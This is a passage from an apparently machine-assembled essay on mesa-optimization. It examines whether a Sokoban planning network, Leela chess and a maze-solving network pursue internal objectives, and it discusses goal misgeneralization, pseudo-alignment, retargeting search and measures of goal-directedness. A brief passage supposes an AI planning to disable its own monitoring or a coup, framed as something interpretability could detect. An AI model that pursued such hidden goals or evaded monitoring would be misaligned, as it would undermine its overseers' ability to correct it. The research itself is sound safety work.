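One difference is that the path activations also spread forwards from the box. In the equation, value comes only from rewards, and a box that hasn't moved gives no reward, so a strong activation next to a box may mean only that the box is there.

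The negative activations at walls represent that a push is impossible under the rules of Sokoban. They don't correspond to anything in the reward either, since walking into a wall only wastes a step. MuZero has separate outputs for the next state, the reward and the value, while a path channel uses one number for both whether a route is possible and how strongly the network favours it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also say that the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the plan with the highest value. If "value" just means activation, this is true by definition. The claim is interesting only if routes with higher activation tend to be better. They do when one route is blocked and the other is open, since the blocked route loses its activation. When both routes work, the one with fewer steps earns more reward, but activation matches this ranking much less well.

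### The missing step penalty

The agent lost 0.1 points per step during training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path activations don't capture the length of a plan. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect sooner.

Suppose that one box is left, and the agent can push it to the target in 6 steps or in 10. (This ignores the walking the agent has to do at corners.) The last push earns 1 point for the box and 10 for finishing the level. Before discounting, the short route returns 11 − 0.6 = 10.4 points and the long one 11 − 1.0 = 10.0. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, a route of n steps returns

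G(n) = 11 · 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97ⁿ⁻¹)

which is 8.89 points for the short route and 7.49 for the long one. Only 0.32 points of this 1.40-point gap come from the step penalty. The rest arises because the final reward comes later, so most of the pressure towards short routes in this example comes from discounting.

Suppose each route needs one arrow per push and grows by one arrow per tick at each end. If neither route has any arrows at the start, the short one connects at tick 3 and the long one at tick 5. The network picks the short route, which also earns more reward.

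But the network's memory may already contain part of a plan. If it holds 8 of the long route's 10 arrows but only 2 of the short route's 6, the long route needs one more tick to complete and the short route needs two.

| | 6-step route | 10-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Return before discounting | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Return with discounting | 8.89 | 7.49 |
| Connects at tick, starting from nothing | 3 | 5 |
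| Connects at tick, with a head start for the long route | 2 | 1 |

The returns are the same in both cases, but the winner of the race changes. (The real network grows its routes less evenly, and it may suppress one before either is complete, so the exact ticks are only illustrative.)

Something like this probably happens without anyone editing the memory. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained sometimes kept to its old route after they opened a shorter one. The old route was already in the agent's plan when the new one began to form, and the winner-takes-all kernels would have helped keep the old one there.

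The network's preference for straight routes may be partly justified, although it looks like another departure from the reward. After pushing a box right, the agent is on its left, and it needs at least two steps to get above the box before pushing it down. Suppose the target is three squares right and three squares down from the box. A staircase route has 6 pushes and 5 turns, so it takes at least 16 steps. A detour that goes up two squares, right three and down five has 10 pushes but only 2 turns, so it may take only 14 steps. The reward depends on the agent's steps, not the length of the box's route, so a network that always chose the fewest pushes would also get some levels wrong.

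### Making the network take the longer route

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses between competing routes. They used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and wrote all but the last two squares of each into the network's starting memory. The network completed both routes and then chose the longer one. The team attributes this choice to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line, which gave the longer route a stronger activation at the target.

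They then changed the starting memory so that the long route lacked three squares and the short one still lacked two. This time the short route won. The level, the lengths of the routes and the returns the agent could earn from them were unchanged. If this was the only box left, the long route would incur 0.6 points more in step penalties than the short one, and its return after discounting would be about 2 points lower.

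Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that what the network really favours here is a valid plan that is close to completion.

The experiment is good evidence that the network doesn't compare the lengths of routes before choosing, but it used a single level and a starting memory that might never occur in ordinary play. In the first version, both routes needed the same number of squares, and the network chose the one with the stronger activation. The choice therefore depends on activation strength as well as on which route connects first.

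Path activations may still contain information about length. Activations weaken as a route grows, so a signal from a distant target should arrive weaker than one from a nearby target, roughly as it would under a discount factor. Writing most of a route into memory by hand may bypass this weakening. In routes that grow naturally, length could still affect activation strength somewhat, even if the network never counts the squares.

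### What the value output measures

The network does estimate the length of its plan, but as part of predicting its return, which is a separate output from its choice of move. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this prediction by counting the active squares in the path channels. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from their 2024 value probes.

Counting the squares in its plan would be a sensible way for the network to estimate the discounted return. In the example with one box left, each additional step lowers that return by about 0.35 points, so the network could start from a fixed amount and subtract something for each square. More boxes would complicate the sum, but the number of planned squares would still be a good guide.

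The value output doesn't choose the route. The policy and the value are separate outputs of the network's final layer, and the value isn't fed back into the planning. Deleting the value output after training wouldn't change the agent's moves.

The value output may still explain how the step penalty shaped the network, even if the network doesn't use the penalty to choose a route. During training, long routes tended to earn less reward than the value output had estimated, so training weakened whatever had made the agent take them. The resulting kernels usually favour short routes, and the network doesn't have to add up the step penalties for each route when it plays.

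This arrangement is normal, because the training method needs an estimate of how well the agent will do with its current policy, and that estimate doesn't have to rank the alternatives. But a researcher who mistook the value output for the network's internal objective would make wrong predictions. If the value output does count squares, it should have favoured the short route in the experiment above, but the network chose the long one. Similarly, Leela's value head often rates a better move above the one its policy head selects.

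### Quick points or finished levels

The agent also tends to put its first boxes on targets too early, which can make the level unsolvable. This looks like a preference for quick points over finishing the level, which would be another mismatch with the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the behaviour might be reasonable given the step penalty, because an agent can sometimes get more reward by solving levels faster, even if it solves fewer of them.

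Whether they are right depends on discounting. Without it, the extra medium levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps add about 0.9 points per level on average. Waiting for six ordinary steps would subtract 0.6 points, so it seems the agent should wait.

With discounting, solving a level 30 steps from now is worth about 6 points instead of roughly 20. The gain from extra thinking falls to about 0.3 points, less than the 0.56 points lost to six step penalties, and waiting also delays every other reward. Even on hard levels, where thinking raises the success rate from 42.8% to 49.7%, the gain is only about 0.4 points. By this rough calculation, an agent that maximised its training objective would wait six steps only where waiting is especially likely to help, not on every difficult level.

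Some of the agent's impatience may come from its training objective, which heavily discounts future rewards. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which concerns the gap between what the programmers want and the training objective, from inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the training objective and the network's internal objective. If the programmers wanted the agent to solve as many levels as possible, this discounting creates an outer gap. Choosing a longer route because it connects first is an inner gap, provided the network has an internal objective at all.

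### Does the network meet the definition?

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but the same paper describes the mesa-objective more loosely, as whatever criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select between outputs. The definitions in the talk by Taufeeque and colleagues are closer to this looser description and don't require an explicit objective. The talk defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer.

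The team has a good case by the loose standard, because it found the criterion inside the network instead of inferring it from behaviour, and showed that interfering with it changes the network's plans. Nobody could do the same with the objective of a bottle cap, which has no internal selection process to interfere with.

An algorithm can also favour short routes without measuring them. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding paths, explores every location one step from the start, then every location two steps away, and so on. The first path it finds to the goal is a shortest one, although it never has to add up and compare path lengths. Most people would still say that it searches for a shortest path. The DRC's race between routes works similarly but less reliably.

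"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al.) gives humans as an example of mesa-optimizers that evolution produced. It assumes that the brain stores an objective function but doesn't identify one. If an objective has to be a single quantity that someone could identify, it isn't obvious that humans have one either.

The case against the claim is that the DRC has no objective, in the sense of something that scores outcomes. Its preferences result from many kernels acting together, and it can choose between two routes before either is complete, so it isn't scoring finished plans. The team also describes nothing in the path channels that corresponds to the ten-point bonus for finishing a level. That bonus depends on all four boxes, while the known mechanism chooses routes for one box at a time.

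The criterion is also limited to Sokoban. The DRC's planning machinery consists of responses to boxes, targets and walls, and it isn't clear what it would mean for it to pursue a very different goal. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* makes a similar point about the maze network, whose range of possible goals is so narrow that the network isn't very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

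The DRC therefore seems to be a mesa-optimizer in the loose sense but not clearly in the strict one. Of the three accounts of a planner's objective, it best fits the one where the criterion is implicit in the planning machinery. The network does represent where boxes should go fairly directly, because it has channels that mark the targets and routes grow from those targets. But researchers haven't found a representation of the preference for short routes, which seems to come mostly from how fast routes grow.

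### A proxy for the reward

If we accept the loose definition, the mismatch fits a pattern that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. In one type, side-effect alignment, pursuing the internal objective happens to increase the reward. Their example is a cleaning robot that tries to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. This keeps the floors clean in training, but afterwards the robot might scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. In the DRC, completing a route early usually produces a short route as a side effect, but not when a longer route has a head start.

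Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour such proxies. If a proxy reliably correlates with the reward, training can build it into the network, which then doesn't have to work out the connection between them each time. They expected limits on computing time to strengthen this effect, and the DRC has only three ticks before each move and loses points if it delays. To compare the lengths of two routes, the DRC would have to keep them separate, count the squares in each and compare the totals. A race gives nearly the same answer in most levels and needs no machinery beyond what the network already uses to build routes.

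Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign, which seems right for this network. When it chooses a longer route, it still gets the box to the target and loses a few tenths of a point in step penalties. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network might skilfully pursue a goal other than the intended one, which here is putting boxes on targets. This network's known failures, such as the fading routes on large boards, don't show it doing that.

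### Readers' doubts about the label

Some doubts about the label predate the study of the weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues posted their 2024 results on LessWrong, one reader asked how they knew that the network used its extra time to search. The reader suggested that it might just be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would, and pointed out that the 2019 definition requires search.

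The later work on the weights answers much of this by showing that routes grow, compete and disappear as the network computes. The contrast with a deeper network was probably misleading anyway, since the ResNets also build and improve plans from one block to the next.

Another reader agreed that the network seemed to be planning, but doubted that it would behave as a utility maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and picks the best one available. The longer-route experiment supports this doubt. On the same level, the same network chose the 13-square route from one starting memory and the 7-square route from another, although both routes led to the same result. Its ranking therefore depended on how much of each plan it had already built. One could still describe the network as maximising something like "finish a valid plan soon", but that objective would apply to the planning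 process, not to the outcomes of the plans.

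## Is there a separate representation of the goal that can be edited?

When Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plan, the agent took a longer route but still pushed the boxes onto the targets. The edits changed how the agent reached its goal without changing the goal. To show that a network represents its goal separately from its plans, researchers would have to change what counts as success and find that the network then makes sensible plans for the new goal.

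If a road closes, a car's navigation system finds another route to the same address. If the driver types in a different address, the same software finds a route there instead. The address field is a goal slot, a separate representation of the goal that someone can overwrite to use the same planning for another goal.

In Sokoban, it isn't obvious what would count as editing the goal. If someone moves a target in the picture of the board, the agent will presumably push a box to the new square, but it is still putting boxes on targets. Getting it to leave boxes in corners, or to keep them off the targets, would be a more fundamental change.

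### Retargeting the search

Goal slots matter to AI safety largely because of a proposal that alignment researcher John Wentworth called "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argued that people with good enough interpretability tools could align an AI directly. They would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and find the process that searches for plans and rewire it to aim at that concept.

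The proposal assumes two things about how networks are organised. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that an AI will form many of the same high-level concepts as people. If it doesn't, it may have no suitable concept to aim the search at. The second is that training produces a search process that can serve many different goals.

Wentworth described this kind of process in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). The process takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. It can start with the tightest constraint instead of generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, might first find a free hour in their calendar, then pick a store near wherever they will be. The same person can find housing for guests or resolve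 a neighbour's complaint, so people seem to have a planning process that accepts new goals.

If retargeting worked, people could set the AI's internal objective directly, so it would match the goal they intended. They would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doesn't think the basic version is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects people would have to compose the target from the AI's own concepts, and probably repeat the retargeting throughout training.

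Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the AI systems people worry about would contain such a search. Heuristics need much less computation than search, so he thought a network might evaluate ten plans, or a million, but its behavior would depend mostly on whatever proposes those plans. Changing how the network chooses between them would then achieve little, because they would all be plans for the old goal.

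Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to the length of the path, wherever the exit is. Another commenter gave a counterexample from chess. If Stockfish's goal were changed to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has, it could still search, but its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would be no help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing.

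In the complete Leela engine, the goal is partly separate and editable. People wrote the engine's tree search, so they could replace the value head, and the rule that scores finished games, with a count of pawns. The search would then favour lines that keep pawns, but the policy network would still propose moves that tend to win. In Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, a long enough search nearly always recovered the winning move, so a new goal could probably overcome the old proposals, but only with a lot of extra search.

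Training put little pressure on either the Sokoban agent or Leela's network to develop a search that accepts arbitrary goals. Success meant the same thing in every training level or game, so building the goal into their heuristics had no disadvantage. The positions of the targets did vary between Sokoban levels, so if the Sokoban agent represents its goal separately, we should expect that representation to contain the target positions and nothing more general.

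### Targets in the Sokoban network

One probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 seems at first to look for a separate representation of the goal. For each square, it predicts whether the agent will put its next box there. Its F1 score was only 54.3 out of 100. When the team used it to edit the network's activations, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% in the best case. The best-case figure is no higher than three independent tries at the average rate would give.

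A similar probe for which box the agent will push next predicted better, with an F1 score of 74.2, but edits made with it were hardly more effective, at 5.5% on average and 15.1% at best.

Even if these edits had worked, they wouldn't have shown that the agent has a separate representation of its goal. The agent has to fill all four targets, and the order in which it fills them is part of its plan. Wentworth made a similar distinction in his exchange with Shah. A search can break a problem into smaller problems and run itself again on each, so it may have many temporary goals at once. Retargeting means changing only the goal of the outermost search, which all the other goals serve.

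The eight "entity" channels in the later study of the network's weights are better candidates. Taufeeque and colleagues report that these channels activate strongly on targets, and that some also activate on boxes or the agent. The channels mostly represent the current board. A regression that used only the current board predicted their activations with an average correlation of 0.71, and adding the future moves of the agent and boxes raised this only to 0.77. One of the channels marks the boxes and targets that the agent hasn't yet dealt with.

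Disabling one of the entity channels changed the outcome on 18 of 20 levels. But this channel responds to targets, boxes and the agent's future positions, so disabling it removes several kinds of information at once. The experiment shows that the network depends on the channel, but not that the channel represents a goal.

A more informative test would be to edit the entity channels so that they represent a target on an ordinary square, then see whether the agent delivers a box there. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report an experiment like this. They found that target channels help stop routes from running past a target, so the edit might only make a route end early.

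The edit might also fail because the encoder would keep starting routes at the real targets in the picture of the board, whatever the entity channels contained. The closest thing the network has to a separate, editable representation of the goal may therefore be the picture, which is outside the network.

### Cheese in a maze

Researchers had more success with a network that controls a simulated mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it for their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarding the mouse for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner instead.

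Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of this network, which has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They began with its behaviour at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese if the cheese was nearby. Straight-line distance affected this choice even after they allowed for path length, although it would not affect a mouse that was only seeking the shortest path to the cheese.

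A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from other mazes. This made little difference if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but it changed the mouse's behaviour if the cheese was somewhere else.

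Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations by hand, in one of the channels, could draw the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This control was only partial, and the edits worked less well for squares further from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference while the network was running made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. They concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, and that its representation of the cheese is redundant and spread over many channels.

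The cheese channels are an editable representation of the goal in a limited sense. Editing them changes where the network represents the cheese as being, much like moving a target in the picture of a Sokoban board. For a system that only finds paths, the destination is the goal, so this is a form of retargeting. But the edits can only specify a place in the maze, so they could not make the mouse avoid cheese or visit every square.

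A mouse that ignores the cheese still heads for the corner, so something other than the cheese channels must be guiding it. This helps explain why the edits worked only partly, and why they worked best near the route to the corner, where both influences draw the mouse the same way. Mini and colleagues found a slot for one of two competing goals, whereas Wentworth's proposal needs a slot for the goal that governs all the others.

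It also isn't clear that this network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues list the maze study among those that find what a network represents but don't analyse the algorithm it uses. Retargeting a search would require a planning process and a goal slot in the same network, and researchers have found only a planning process in Sokoban and only a partial goal slot in the maze.

### Is Leela trying to win?

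Jenner didn't expect to find a separate, editable representation of the goal in Leela's network. He thinks any search in it would be specific to chess and would probably rely on many heuristics. His team didn't explicitly look for a retargetable search, meaning one whose goal can be changed, but he considers it "quite unlikely" that Leela has one. This is partly why he considered the project good science but of limited use for AI safety. The usual safety reasons for studying learned search assume a compact objective that people could find and replace.

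One reader thought he was underrating the work, because if similar methods worked on future AI systems that make sophisticated plans in the real world, people could predict the later actions that a system's current actions were meant to set up. They could tell whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit representation of its objective.

Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post had implied, but he gave several reasons why the method might not work outside chess. Look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess. Chess also has clearly defined positions and moves, so researchers know what to look for inside the network. A network's model of the real world would be much messier.

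His team also had chess engines far stronger than Leela's network. These gave them the correct reason for each move, so they could choose positions where they were fairly sure which line Leela was considering and train their probes on those. With an AI acting in the real world, there might be no examples where anyone knows for certain why it did something.

Jenner compared detecting a coup to finding out whether Leela is really "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning. He didn't think his team's results could answer this, though he was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work on Leela could. In a puzzle, for example, a probe can predict that a rook will go to h4, where it gives checkmate. A network that cared only about attacking the enemy king might make the same move, so predicting the move isn't enough to identify the network's aim.

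The reader's argument still seems strong for the most dangerous plans. If an AI's activations represented the steps of disabling its own monitoring, people would want to stop it before working out why it was doing this. But its plans would let them predict its behavior only as far ahead as it had already planned. Knowing its objective would also help them predict what it would do in situations it hasn't yet encountered.

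### What a failed edit shows

The attempts to edit the Sokoban network's next target may have failed because the network has no separate representation of it. Alternatively, the probe may have found the wrong activations, or the edits may have left contradictory information elsewhere in the network.

The low F1 score of the next-target probe makes the second explanation plausible. A route to a target is a series of arrows, so a probe could partly predict the next target by detecting the arrows that lead into it. Changing the activations the probe reads at the target's square would then alter the end of the route, but not whatever made the network choose it. In their informal notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues list the next target as a possible meaning of one channel, which mainly represents upward pushes and shows the next target only some of the time.

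Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that contradictory information was the cause, because they had edited only one square at a time. Redundancy could cause a similar problem in the maze network, because the unedited channels would still encode the cheese's real location.

The next-target result could also be an underestimate. The first result for the agent's own path was too low, because edits to that path worked much better once the team changed individual channels instead of using a probe.

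It is also hard to show that an agent has no separate representation of its goal. *Searching for Search* argues that people have little idea which algorithms neural networks will learn and lack a clear general notion of what search is. A researcher who doesn't know what form the search takes can't know whether they have checked every place the goal might be represented.

Researchers could also look for an objective by training an agent until it knows its environment well, then continuing with a different reward and checking which weights change most. If the agent stored its goal separately, most of the changes might be there. However, the weights that changed most wouldn't necessarily hold the goal, because the new reward would also change the agent's heuristics, and perhaps how it represents its environment. The method works only if the agent derives its behaviour from its goal as it runs,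 which is close to what the experiment is meant to test.

The study of the Sokoban network's weights is better evidence on this question than the failed edits. The network implicitly prefers short routes, but other channels can also favour or discourage a route by adding or subtracting activation, so the standard for choosing routes need not be stored in any one place. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if agents built on language models search internally, people will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. In the Sokoban network, correcting the goal would probably mean changing many of the planning kernels.

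## How could one test whether a planning agent pursues a single objective?

Every possible behaviour maximises some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The claim that an agent pursues a single objective is therefore trivially true unless we restrict which objectives count.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how far this problem goes. They wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They described a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, well or badly. If π is the person's policy, then

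p(R) = π

An observer who knows π perfectly still can't recover R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three trivial explanations fit every policy:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for each action that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

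The last pair is an example of a general pattern. If a planner and a reward function explain some behaviour, so does a planner that seeks the lowest reward, paired with the same reward function with its sign reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these explanations out. The trivial ones are among the simplest, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, and the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. An observer needs some assumptions about planners or rewards that don't come from the behaviour.

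Researchers who study a network can examine its planner as well as its behaviour. Someone who saw only the Sokoban agent's usual preference for short routes could explain it by a reward that penalises steps or by a planner that finds short routes first. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the longer route a head start in planning, the network chose it even though the returns hadn't changed, which favours the second explanation.

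### A detour with no consistent price

Suppose an agent can collect an extra unit of reward by leaving its direct path. In level A it makes a 15-step detour to get the unit. In level B it refuses an 8-step detour for the same unit. If each step costs the agent c, the detour in level A is worth making only if

1 − 15c > 0, so c < 0.067

and the detour in level B is worth refusing only if

1 − 8c < 0, so c > 0.125

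No single penalty per step is consistent with both choices. With the penalty of 0.1 used to train the Sokoban agent, both would be mistakes, because taking the detour in level A loses 0.5 points and skipping the one in level B forgoes a gain of 0.2.

The choices might still be consistent if the two levels differed in the other rewards available. With a discount factor of 0.97, delaying a ten-point bonus by eight steps lowers its value by about 22%, or up to 2.2 points. An agent with a small penalty per step could sensibly refuse the detour in level B if it was about to earn that bonus, and accept the one in level A if there was nothing else left to win. A fair test has to use levels where the agent's other possible gains and losses are the same.

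Even if the levels match in this way, a richer reward function can still explain the agent's choices with a single objective. For example, level A might be an open room and level B a narrow corridor, with a penalty of 0.05 points per step in rooms and 0.15 in corridors. The detours would then lose the agent 0.75 and 1.2 points, and both choices are optimal under this reward function.

This explanation uses two adjustable numbers to fit two observations, so the fit is no evidence for it. But it also predicts that in other corridors, the agent should accept a 6-step detour, which loses 0.9 points, and refuse a 7-step one, which loses 1.05. If the agent does so in dozens of new levels, it would be reasonable to say that it has a single objective that includes avoiding corridors. If each new level needs its own exception, the reward function is becoming a list of what the agent did.

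One could test whether an agent pursues a single objective by choosing a limited class of reward functions in advance, fitting one of them to the agent's choices in some levels, and checking whether it predicts the agent's choices in other levels. How limited the class should be is partly a matter of judgement.

### Measuring goal-directedness

There is no agreed mathematical definition of a goal, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats one as still pending. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better someone can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function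 U than by guessing at random.

To make such predictions, one needs a model of how an agent that pursues U behaves, including one that does so badly. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that still achieves a given average utility. For a single decision, it is

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β · U(s, b)) over all actions b)

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. The number β sets how reliably the agent pursues U. It picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is large. In a game where each decision offers n actions, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

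MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that occur when it follows π. (For a series of decisions, the formula for π_β also has to take later choices into account.)

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

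When nobody knows what the agent might be pursuing, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. They can define utility over the environment's states, not the agent's actions, to exclude the trivial function that rewards whatever the agent does.

The two detours show a weakness in the standard version. If β is positive, no cost per step predicts the two choices better than a coin toss, so the agent scores zero. But MacDermott and colleagues also allow a negative β, because they consider an agent that reliably does the worst thing as goal-directed as one that reliably does the best. A cost of 0.1 per step then predicts both choices perfectly, and the agent gets the maximum score for avoiding reward. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation again. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives such agents negative scores. More data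 would also help, since an agent that really avoided reward would refuse a one-step detour too.

MEG can't distinguish a planner from a table of heuristics that behaves the same way, because its formula uses only the policy. A Sokoban network that plans and an enormous table that lists the same move for every situation would get identical scores for every utility function. If the two act differently in unfamiliar levels, their scores there may differ as well, but a high score still wouldn't show that either contains an objective.

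The measure may also point to a narrower goal than the one in training. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well on an easy task by accident. The agent's score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because it always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if reaching those were its only goal. A Sokoban agent that fills the nearest target first could also look as if its goal were to fill only that target.

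MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables a researcher chooses to measure and covers only the situations the agent encounters. They suggest that examining a network's internal algorithm could eventually give more robust answers.

### Is there a fact about what the agent wants?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either behaviour or internal evidence can give an objective answer. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Some of their arguments are stronger than others for agents that play games.

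Their argument about granularity applies to any agent. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always add further conditions. A Sokoban agent might aim to finish the level or to finish it within 100 steps. Experiments can distinguish between particular candidates. For instance, the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built distinguish an agent that aims to finish the level from one that aims to put the nearest box on a target as soon as possible. But no experiment can show that the list of candidates is complete.

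Another argument against measuring an agent's objective is that its choices sometimes make no difference. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. This is more a reason to choose test situations carefully than to give up on measurement. In Sokoban, once a box is permanently stuck away from the targets, the agent can't finish the level, so its moves can't show whether it wants to.

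Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another. For example, a mouse that sees a rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing. This problem doesn't arise in Sokoban, which has only one agent. In chess, researchers can usually tell which moves help a player win without modelling the opponent's beliefs, because both players see the whole board and strong engines can estimate how well a move does against good replies.

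Their main objection to internal evidence is that different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

The experiment is a good reason not to expect one goal detector to work on every network, but it is less relevant to careful study of a single network. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so goals are hard to find by inspecting raw weights. The Sokoban researchers instead observed the network's activations during play, changed them and checked what the agent did. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar planning structure in four other networks of the same design, so the mechanism doesn't vary arbitrarily, at least within that design.

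Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a network might not represent its goal at all. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in mouse brains track progress through a task. This tracking could guide the mice without an explicit representation of the goal. The Sokoban network may be a partial example, because it represents the targets but its choice between routes depends on how close each route is to completion.

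Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents. Their criticism counts against claims to have found the one thing an agent really wants, but much less against claims that one specified objective predicts an agent's choices better than another.

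### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent that walks away from its goal may have another goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing an agent's actions with a map of its surroundings that they decoded from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. It saw a grid of walls and open squares as text, and the prompt told it to reach a marked goal in as few steps as possible. (It therefore differs from the Sokoban agent, which had to learn from reward what to aim for.)

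The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with anything from no obstacles to a dense maze, and the agent attempted each grid ten times. It chose optimal moves less often as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its errors depended on the grid's difficulty and not on a preferred direction.

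A second set of grids tested whether keys also attracted the agent. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

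Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt may be partly responsible, because in these experiments it also explained at length how to collect and use keys.

To decode the agent's map, researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on activations from one of the model's middle layers, recorded just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe classified each square as a wall, open space, the agent or the goal, and was right about 70 to 75% of the time. It often misplaced the agent and the goal, but usually by less than two squares. A linear probe was right only 39% of the time, so the information isn't stored in a simple form.

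The researchers then calculated the best moves on both the decoded map and the real grid:

| Comparison | Average |
|---|---|
| Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | 82.5% |
| Moves that were optimal on the real grid | 86.9% |
| Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, share that were optimal on the decoded map | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent's actions are broadly consistent with its internal map, and that a substantial share of its failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. More generally, they argue that researchers need to examine an agent's internals as well as its behaviour.

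The 57.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an incorrect map will sometimes fit a wrong move by chance. The decoded map explained 88.4% of wrong moves in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in dense mazes. With few walls, two of the four directions are often equally good, so chance matches are more likely. Repeating the calculation with the goal misplaced by a square or two would show how much of the fit is due to chance.

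The real grid also predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid in 86.6% of cases on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. The model presumably has more accurate information than the probe recovers. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by accepting moves that were optimal for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal, which they interpret as planning under uncertainty. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

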